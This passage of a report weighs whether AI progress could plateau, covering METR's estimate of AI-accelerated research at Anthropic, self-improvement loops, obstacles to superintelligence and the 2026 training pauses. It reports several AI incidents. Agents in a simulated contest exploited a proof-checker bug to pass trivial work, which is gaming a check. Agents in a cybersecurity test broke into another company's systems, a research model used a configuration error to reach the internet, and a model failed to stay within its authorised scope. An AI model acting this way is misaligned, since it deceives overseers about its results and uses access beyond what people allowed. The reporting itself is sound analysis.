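Progress is also limited by the time pre-training takes, which is weeks or months however quickly the researchers work. If the final training run takes a fifth of the time between one model and the next, researchers who work ten times as fast would speed up the whole cycle by a factor of 3.6. Even researchers who worked instantly would speed it up only by a factor of five.

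### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic rates how much of its own research its Claude models do. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Claude led almost none of it from start to finish at the start of 2026 and about a quarter by August, with people supervising. Naam notes that in the same data AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely on its own.

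If AI did 90% of the research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go ten times as fast. At 50%, it would go twice as fast. According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's ratings that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. Automating the last few per cent would increase speed the most, but a trend that begins near zero is weak evidence of how soon that will happen.

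OpenAI's agents could not reliably work alone in the first seven months of 2026. According to OpenAI figures reported by Naam, they succeeded without human help 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If failures were independent, an agent would complete 20 such tasks in a row only 5% of the time, though an agent that noticed and corrected its own errors would do better. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

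In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), who was lead author on METR's time horizon paper, argues that under standard economic models this means coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher gets done. One such model treats coding as a third of research and holds the rest constant, so eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8^(1/3), or 2. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

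### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

These figures describe AI's part in the work rather than its effect on the resulting models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the first outside study of that effect with extensive access to a developer's data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

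They examined training compute, staff numbers, records of algorithmic efficiency and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 people. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of those models finished training between July and October. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered other evidence and judges that progress is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

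METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Rodriguez says that a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. The timing also suggests that AI contributed, since progress sped up around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

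AI's share of the progress is smaller than its 80% share of the increase in pace. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would be 1.2. AI would then be responsible for 40% of Anthropic's current progress. METR was told that AI helps mainly by assisting people, with early signs of a larger role for fully autonomous work. One researcher described discovering promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked.

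METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This counts against an imminent plateau at Anthropic. But METR has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. The finding also covers only one of the ten years in question.

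### How firm is the doubling?

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that was not public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to thezvi, the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal.

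Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders cannot check whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusion, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

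The public estimate also depends on how METR analyses the data. Bot Mutiny reports that the index gives an acceleration of 1.1 to 2.9 times across METR's alternative choices. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

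A plateau concerns the best AI systems, whichever company makes them, so the lower figure matters more here. If Anthropic was partly catching up, its doubled pace overstates how fast the frontier is moving. The public ECI has risen at a steady rate since late 2024, which also suggests a smaller acceleration across the industry. But Anthropic's unreleased models may be ahead of any model in the public index, so the public trend could be out of date.

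Ord also reaches 1.4, but in a different way, according to Rodriguez. He argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Suppose a model family used to gain 10 points a year and has just gained 19. If 5 of those points came from a jump that will not recur, the lasting pace is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted, leaving only the test scores. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tried to check the finding with public data. He expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced.

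| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |
| Index of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| Ord's reading of the index | 1.4 |

All of these estimates concern well-specified tasks that are easy to grade, and Anthropic's progress on work that needs judgment could have sped up less. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints METR's list of other reasons the figure might be too high, such as unusually slow progress at Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterward look like an acceleration.

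METR also gives reasons the figure might be too low. Some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has at times understated real-world effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where test scores have barely accelerated while AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### Anthropic's own verdict

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In its public report in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report, whose central estimate of the speedup was just below two. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"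 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's position changed within two weeks in November. Its draft share prospectus had said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The technical report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that the model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, an amended prospectus declared the threshold met, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic based that decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

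That makes the declaration partly a forecast, so it is weaker evidence of a doubled pace than its wording suggests. Anthropic was about to sell shares, which gave it a reason to make its progress look fast, although false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. On 5 November McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish a separate report in the coming weeks on the speed of its progress. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote at the end of the month that AI cannot yet build its own successor but might be able to soon.

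### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

Doubling the pace of progress requires making researchers far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

Her calculation begins with the fact that capability comes from both compute and algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. Let p be the overall pace compared with before, and s the share of progress that used to come from algorithms. Algorithms then have to improve at

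1 + (p − 1)/s

times their old rate. For a doubled pace this is 3 if algorithms used to supply half of the progress and 2.5 if they supplied two thirds. Cotra works with a range of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and about AI's part in it.

Next she gives labour and experiment compute equal weight in research, as in the formula above. Labour then has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Finally, faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing to hold the new pace. She estimates that the required increase reaches roughly tenfold after several months.

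She means that each researcher does everything ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate and many research steps must be done in sequence.

The result is very sensitive to its inputs. The table assumes that algorithms previously supplied half of all progress and leaves out the allowance for harder ideas.

| Overall pace | Required pace of algorithms | Speed-up if labour has a weight of 0.7 | Weight of 0.5 | Weight of 0.3 |
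|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.8 | 9 | 39 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 25 | about 210 |

If Ord's 1.4 is right and labour matters more than compute, AI would only have to make researchers about twice as fast, which is close to Kwa's lower limit. If the pace has doubled and compute matters more, AI would have to make them nearly 40 times as fast, which is hard to believe. A doubled pace is therefore plausible only if labour matters at least about as much as experiment compute, or if better algorithms have greatly reduced the compute that experiments need.

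The allowance for harder ideas may be too small. Suppose that before AI helped, algorithms improved threefold a year while research staff grew 1.6-fold and experiment compute 2.2-fold. With equal weights and λ = 1, β must be about 0.57 for that pace to stay steady. Six months of algorithmic progress at 2.5 times the old rate would leave algorithms 2.3 times as good as they would otherwise have been, and progress from the same effort would fall by a factor of 1.6. To keep up the 2.5-fold pace, the speed-up would have to rise from about 6 to 16 within those six months, and to about 41 after a year.

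Cotra notes that her figure fits what Anthropic's staff report. In informal polls on the company's chat system, they estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. But Infobae reports that METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and one person's gain is not a gain for the whole company. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and for how the company framed the questions. In METR's own trial, programmers who believed AI had made them faster had slowed down. The agreement between Cotra's 10 and the staff's 12 therefore adds little, given how widely the calculated figure varies.

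### Does the speed-up compound?

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. As Rodriguez describes it, two years of progress would take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks.

The model gives a way to check this sequence. Two years of progress at the old rate included a ninefold improvement in algorithms. At λ − β = +0.3, each further ninefold improvement takes 0.52 times as long as the last, which is almost exactly the halving that Rodriguez describes. At −0.3, each takes 1.9 times as long, so after one year at double speed, the next ninefold improvement would take nearly two years, and algorithms would be back to about their old pace.

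A doubled pace over one year could occur whether or not progress is compounding. AI went from contributing little to Anthropic's research to contributing a great deal, which would speed up progress once even if the feedback loop were weak. A pace that keeps rising as the models improve would be evidence of compounding. Rodriguez describes Anthropic's scores as a line that suddenly became about twice as steep, which looks more like a single change of pace. METR's finding that some growth rates have risen further suggests compounding, but the details are redacted.

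Progress has at least been faster than some experts expected. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, thezvi reports. He now calls METR's assessment a major reason to expect faster progress. If Ord's figure of 1.4 is correct, Greenblatt's prediction was only slightly too low.

### The case that the loop is too weak

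In September 2026, two months before METR's assessment, Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a simplified model where a strength of 1 is just enough for self-sustaining progress, today's loop would have a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. An initial improvement of 10% would then lead to a further 1% to 2%, followed by ever smaller gains, for a total of about 11% to 12.5%. AI would add to progress, but progress would still depend on people and compute from outside the loop.

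Naam distinguishes five kinds of AI self-improvement. They range from AI that makes human researchers more productive, through increasingly autonomous research with diminishing returns, to a runaway loop. He sees progress on the two weakest kinds. He expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually, but doubts it will become a runaway loop without a major conceptual breakthrough.

His argument also rests on how easily a machine can check its work. In chess, formal mathematics and parts of programming, software can generate endless practice problems and check the answers without waiting for people or physical experiments. Naam expects superhuman AI in such fields and thinks it already exists in some. Research as a whole is harder to check, because someone has to decide which questions are worth asking and whether a surprising result is real. Kinniment and colleagues tested some of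 these skills in November, and the models did worse than people.

METR's assessment is evidence against Naam's estimate, but it isn't conclusive. In the simplified loop, AI's share of current progress equals the loop's strength, so Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2 means AI accounts for at most 20% of progress. METR's central figures imply 40%, but a pace of 1.4, with AI still causing 80% of the increase, would imply 23%, close to the top of Naam's range. Even at 40%, the loop would be well short of sustaining itself.

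The comparison is rough, because AI's current share does not show how much more it will contribute when the models improve again. The strength could rise sharply if AI can soon do whole projects without waiting for people, or stop rising if human judgment remains the bottleneck, even as models write more of the code.

It would help to measure how much extra AI labour adds to research. In July 2026 METR proposed an "expenditure horizon" as a measure of how well agents optimise, and illustrated it with NanoGPT, a small language model. In the same week it published Cunningham's survey of ways to compare agents by how their results change with spending and how those results compare with people's. Such measures matter for the loop because extra research effort adds less if agents run out of useful ideas as their budgets grow. But results on a small model may not carry over to the frontier, where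 a single experiment can be very expensive.

### Which walls faster research could get past

AI that does AI research could help most against a slowdown in compute growth. In the last section's example, training compute growth falls from fivefold to 1.4-fold a year, while algorithms improve threefold a year. To keep effective compute growing 15-fold a year, algorithms would have to improve 10.7-fold a year, which is 2.2 times as fast as before on a log scale. If METR is right about the doubling, Cotra's first step implies that Anthropic's algorithms are already improving at about that rate.

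Sustaining that pace would be harder than reaching it. Under the same assumptions, including a β of 0.57 and experiment compute growth that also slows to 1.4-fold a year, total research labour would have to grow about 11-fold a year. That is barely possible if AI labour grows in step with the 10.7-fold improvement in algorithms and new chips add a little more. If experiment compute had been growing fourfold a year before the slowdown instead of 2.2-fold, β would be 0.84 and labour would have to grow 39-fold a year. AI that does research could then only partly offset the slowdown.

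A shortage of training data is partly a research problem too. AI can write training environments, filter text and look for methods that learn more from each example. It could help least with training for open-ended work, because AI that lacks judgment would struggle to provide good training signals there.

AI research cannot quickly make up for a shortage of chips or power stations, because a chip factory takes four to five years to build. Better algorithms would let developers do more with the chips they have, and AI might find better chip designs, but a long interruption in supply would still reduce the number of experiments AI could run to improve itself. Investors could also reduce it by cutting funding. If AI-driven research needs more compute each year to keep its pace, it would be vulnerable to such cuts just when its returns were slowing.

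## What could stop progress between human level and superintelligence?

AI that matched human experts would be most likely to stall in fields where nobody can tell whether an answer is better than the best human one. Human level has not been a barrier where a program can check the answer. Game-playing systems passed it years ago, and in 2026 AI systems helped to prove results that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Slow experiments and large computations are also more likely to delay progress than to stop it.

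### Four routes and their obstacles

Genewein and colleagues place AGI at the level of the median human and describe four routes from there to superintelligence. AI could advance along several of these routes at once. The table lists the obstacles they consider most plausible.

| Route | How it would work | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Larger models, more data and more compute | Money, chips and energy; too little good data; a ceiling on today's methods; no good test of superhuman ability |
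| New methods | Different designs or ways of learning | Ideas become harder to find; a new method may show its value only at large scale |
| Groups of AI systems | Many copies divide up the work | Compute and energy; the effort of coordination |
| Self-improvement | AI does AI research | Experiments and hardware take time; returns diminish; feedback is unreliable |

Whether progress stalls at human level depends mostly on groups of AI systems, which could exceed human ability even if no single system did. A developer can copy a trained system, including everything it has learned, and start more copies within hours. Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate that the population of AI systems could grow 25-fold a year. At that rate, 1,000 copies would become more than 15 million in three years. Genewein and colleagues therefore consider a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely, at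 least for groups.

It is unclear which problems groups can solve better than individuals. Mathematics seems to be one field where groups help. In September 2026, OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on a famous problem about fluid flow, and they produced a proof in 88 hours, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. That is about a century of continuous work for one agent. But a program can check a long proof one step at a time. Agents writing a company's strategy would have no such way to tell which of them was right, and copies of the same system might all make the same mistake.

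### Can AI outgrow human examples?

Pre-training relies on text that people wrote, which contains no superhuman examples. Genewein and colleagues discuss a strong version of this limit, the "abstraction barrier" proposed by co-author Alexander Lerchner. Today's models learned concepts such as force and causality from people who had already worked them out. A model that could only recombine existing concepts might be faster and better informed than any person and still never form a new concept.

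In one thought experiment meant to illustrate the barrier, a modern model's training text contains only science from before Newton. Its proponents think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. But people before Newton could not have done that either, because getting from Newton to Einstein took more than two centuries of observation, experiment and new mathematics. The example shows the limits of learning from old text, which would apply to people as well as to AI.

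Games show how a system can do without human examples. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had trained on thousands of human games. Its successor AlphaZero started from the rules alone and played against itself, in a loop with three steps:

1. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning.
2. A search looks several moves ahead and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
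3. Training adjusts the network to imitate the search and to predict the actual winner, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go. The rules determine the winner of every game, so the training signal stays accurate however strong the players become. Genewein and colleagues note that training loops like this often level off and give AlphaZero as an example, but it levelled off well above human strength.

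### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematical arguments can be checked almost as strictly as moves in a game. Lean, a programming language for writing such arguments, rejects any step that does not follow from the earlier ones. A model can try thousands of arguments, most of them flawed, and keep one that passes.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a series of results that began in May 2026, when an OpenAI model resolved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős. The table shows the main results since then.

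| Date | Result | Produced by | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes: a fluid under an outside force can reach infinite speed | OpenAI | Experts believe the proof, but the paper and the Lean code differ |
| October | 706 results released together | OpenAI | Many have Lean proofs |
| 26 October | Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions; disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI | Experts are studying the published output |
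| 26 October | Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, is mathematically sound | OpenAI | OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge with Anthropic's Claude | Outside experts have certified the Lean proof |
| 20 November | Navier–Stokes without an outside force | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with AI | No outside check yet |

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how far the number of primes up to a given point can differ from a formula's estimate. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it in 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, specialists from the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, and several independent checkers had accepted it.

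Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement in the file, so someone also has to check that the statement expresses the real problem. By 25 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities had used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's statement with a definition vetted by experts. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) nevertheless reported that day that nobody outside the team had confirmed the statement.

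Andrew Sutherland of MIT also checked the proof, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

The Navier–Stokes results are less secure. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a written proof and a Lean version. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof but had learned little from its 166 dense pages. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean code does not match the paper. Hansen thinks the code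 still solves the problem, and OpenAI suggests its models may have found two different proofs. The stronger result by Alpöge and Buckmaster depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released.

The Riemann proof is strong evidence that human examples do not limit AI where a program can check the work, but Alpöge chose the approach. Claude supplied key steps that he says he does not yet fully understand. Humans may also have been able to solve the problem alone. Mathematicians are still checking a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

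The proof could also test the abstraction barrier. In March the mathematician Terence Tao said that proving the hypothesis would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. If mathematicians find a new concept in Claude's part of the argument, the barrier will look much weaker. They do not yet understand the proof well enough to tell.

### Answers that people cannot check

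Most fields have nothing like Lean. Developers train models to write essays or give advice partly by asking people which of two answers is better, and people judge less reliably as the answers approach the limits of their own ability.

Suppose several judges vote independently on which of two answers is better. If each judge is right 90% of the time, a majority of three will be right 97% of the time. If each is right only 55% of the time, reaching 97% takes about 360 judges, and at 51% it takes about 9,000. If the judges share a bias, such as a preference for confident answers, adding more judges will not correct it.

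Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty the "evaluation problem". Training pushes a model towards whatever earns a high score, including mistakes that the scorer misses. Even mathematics gives a reliable signal only if the proof checker works. They describe a study in which AI agents tried to prove conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, though some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers.

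Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that performance may plateau where no automatic method can rate the answers, even with unlimited effective compute. He adds that an infinite time horizon on METR's tests would mean only that a model is perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in those tests.

AI could help people judge difficult answers by pointing out errors or splitting the answers into parts that are easier to check. Skills that models learn in mathematics and coding might also carry over to other work. But Understanding AI says models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The models' poor results on METR's judgment tasks in November are consistent with that.

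Some judgments can be checked against outcomes, such as whether a forecast comes true or a business makes money. Those outcomes can provide a training signal that does not depend on human judges, but the signal is often noisy and may take years to arrive.

### Waiting for the physical world

Faster thinking can reduce the number of experiments, but it does not make cells grow faster or shorten a clinical trial. Suppose one of 1,000 compounds works and each test takes a month. A researcher who tests them one by one in random order needs about 500 months, or 42 years, on average. One who can narrow the list to ten needs five and a half months. One who can identify the right compound by reasoning alone still needs a month to confirm it. Narrowing the list to ten therefore saves more than 41 years, while any further improvement in reasoning can save at most another four and a half months.

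*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) simulates how long agents at five levels of intelligence take to make every improvement open to them. Agents at the top of the scale are only 1.02 to 1.12 times as fast as superintelligent ones. In a digital setting, chokepoints reduce the superintelligent agent's speed advantage over an ordinary agent from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they illustrate how the gains from greater intelligence could be limited, but don't measure that limit in real research.

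Genewein and colleagues suggest that if AI has to test new concepts against reality, its intelligence might grow only as fast as experimental science. Simulations could replace some experiments, but they are too inaccurate for others, such as those involving new organisms or long-range weather. This limit would usually slow progress rather than stop it, because knowledge would still accumulate. Progress could plateau, however, if the next improvement depended on experiments that took many years.

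### Problems too costly for any intelligence

The combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described still puts large cases of some problems out of reach. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a search through every combination of yes-or-no choices can handle only 33 more choices after ten years.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that no algorithm can avoid this kind of exponential growth for one well-known problem. If OpenAI's disproof is correct, faster algorithms exist. They could still be far too slow for large cases, because a running time that grows less than exponentially can still be enormous.

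Computational limits rarely explain a stall at human level, because people face them too. Genewein and colleagues point out that even a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess, since the number of possible games is too large. Yet chess programs beat every human champion by finding very good moves with a feasible amount of computation. Computational limits would stop AI near human level only on problems where human experts already do almost as well as any feasible method.

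### Is human level a natural stopping point?

*But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, concedes that "it isn't clear" whether any important obstacles remain, but argues that researchers will probably overcome any that do. They have already taught machines to recognise images, win at Go and hold a conversation, and private investment in AI was more than twenty times higher in 2025 than in 2012.

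This argument gives human level no special status. But people could already recognise images and hold conversations, so researchers had plenty of human examples to train AI on. Among the successes in images, conversation and games, only the one in games went far beyond human ability, and games have a clear winner. The record is therefore weaker evidence about superhuman ability in fields where results can't be checked reliably.

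Genewein and colleagues give a more direct reason to expect AI to pass human level. A digital system can process several books in seconds, keep far more in working memory than a person can, and share what it learns with its copies. These advantages grow with computing power and don't stop growing at human level.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues, by contrast, that extra reasoning ability brings diminishing returns in the real world. It draws on the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that many practical tasks involve uncertainty that no intelligence can remove. If the available evidence allows at most 70% accuracy in predicting an outcome, and experts already reach 67%, a superintelligence can add only three percentage points.

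Chess ratings help reconcile the two arguments. On the standard Elo scale, a 400-point advantage makes the odds of winning ten to one. The table shows a program's chance of beating a human champion as the program improves, leaving out draws.

| Advantage over the champion | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% |
| 400 points | 91% |
| 800 points | 99% |
| 1,200 points | 99.9% |

The program's results against the champion soon stop improving much, although each version beats the one before it in about ten games out of eleven. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument can therefore be right about results on a fixed task even if ability keeps rising. In contests such as cybersecurity, where opponents improve too, further gains in ability would still be valuable.

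### Which fields could level off

AI progress is most likely to continue well beyond human level in formal mathematics, games and software with clear tests. AI could also pass human level in experimental science, at a pace that depends on how quickly laboratories can test ideas. In forecasting, it could level off close to the best human experts wherever most of the remaining error is due to chance. Progress in strategy, philosophy and choosing research questions could stall near the level of the best human judges until researchers find a better training signal.

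Such a split would keep AI below superintelligence, which Genewein and colleagues define as superhuman ability at virtually all tasks. The best systems would still be improving in some fields, so this would not be a general plateau.

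## Could developers or governments halt progress by choice?

Developers can stop training whenever they like, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026, though only for weeks. To count as a plateau, a halt would have to last more than two years and cover every leading developer in the United States and China. Neither government appears to want one. Unlike a plateau caused by a technical limit, a chosen halt may be followed by unusually fast progress, because chips and ideas can accumulate while training is paused.

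### The pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic had found similar but less severe incidents of its own and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

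In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the pause at 11 days. Reuters reported in the same period that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

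Anthropic's longest delay was postponing pre-training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by the company's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), describes this and other steps Anthropic had already taken, and calls for legislation.

| Period | Developer | What it held back | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks |
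| August | Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| October | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least 6 weeks |

Pauses this short barely affect the trend. If time horizons double every four months, a six-week delay makes the horizon at any given date about a fifth shorter than it would have been. METR's error on a single model is far larger than that, so nobody could detect the delay on its chart. The real effect is probably even smaller, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

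Withholding a model from release does little to limit capability, since the developer still has it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. If several companies kept their best models private, public test scores could level off while capability kept rising.

### Slower progress by agreement

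Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. The occasion was an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Amodei (2026) argued that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He added that pacing does not mean halting training. If developers took four years to make two years of progress, a four-month doubling time for the time horizon would become eight months, and the horizon would still grow about 23-fold in three years.

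On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and none of those measures limits training.

The United States and China agreed in the same month to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share ways to test advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control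 of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

The proposals of 30 November go further. Amodei wants a law barring a much more capable model from helping to develop the next frontier models for its first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström finds 14 days hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI builds its own successors. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The longer waits come close to the extra year or two Amodei wants, but the real delay would be shorter because older models could keep helping with research during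 each wait.

On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would deliberately cap AI capability, but if it allowed systems that far exceed the best humans, it would not prevent superintelligence.

### What a two-year pause would do

Suppose every developer stops training new frontier models at the start of 2027 and resumes at the start of 2029. How far this sets capability back depends on what accumulates in the meantime. Genewein and colleagues' yearly factors for computing power per dollar, investment and algorithms multiply to 11.25, so one year of normal progress is an 11.25-fold increase in effective compute. If the effective compute available for the next training run grows g-fold a year during the pause, the lasting delay is:

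delay in years = 2 × (1 − ln(g) / ln(11.25))

If nothing accumulates, g is 1 and the delay is the full two years. If chips keep improving 1.5-fold a year and algorithms improve at half their usual rate on a log scale, g is about 2.6 and the delay is 1.2 years. If companies also keep increasing their investment 2.5-fold a year, g is about 6.5 and the delay is five months.

This illustrative timeline shows capability in years of normal progress beyond the models of early 2027. It assumes that, within a year of resuming, developers use up everything they have accumulated.

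| Start of year | No pause | Nothing accumulates | Chips and some ideas accumulate | Investment grows too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2028 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2029 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2030 | 3 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 2031 | 4 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

A two-year pause would not meet this report's test for a plateau, which is a time horizon that less than doubles in three years. Even if no chips or ideas accumulated during the pause, developers would make a year of progress by 2030, and at a seven-month doubling time the horizon would grow 3.3-fold. The pause would have to last about two years and five months to meet the test, or longer if chips and ideas did accumulate.

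A pause could also delay progress by more than its own length. If investors withdrew and chipmakers cancelled new factories, computing power would grow more slowly for years after training resumed.

### What a lasting halt would need

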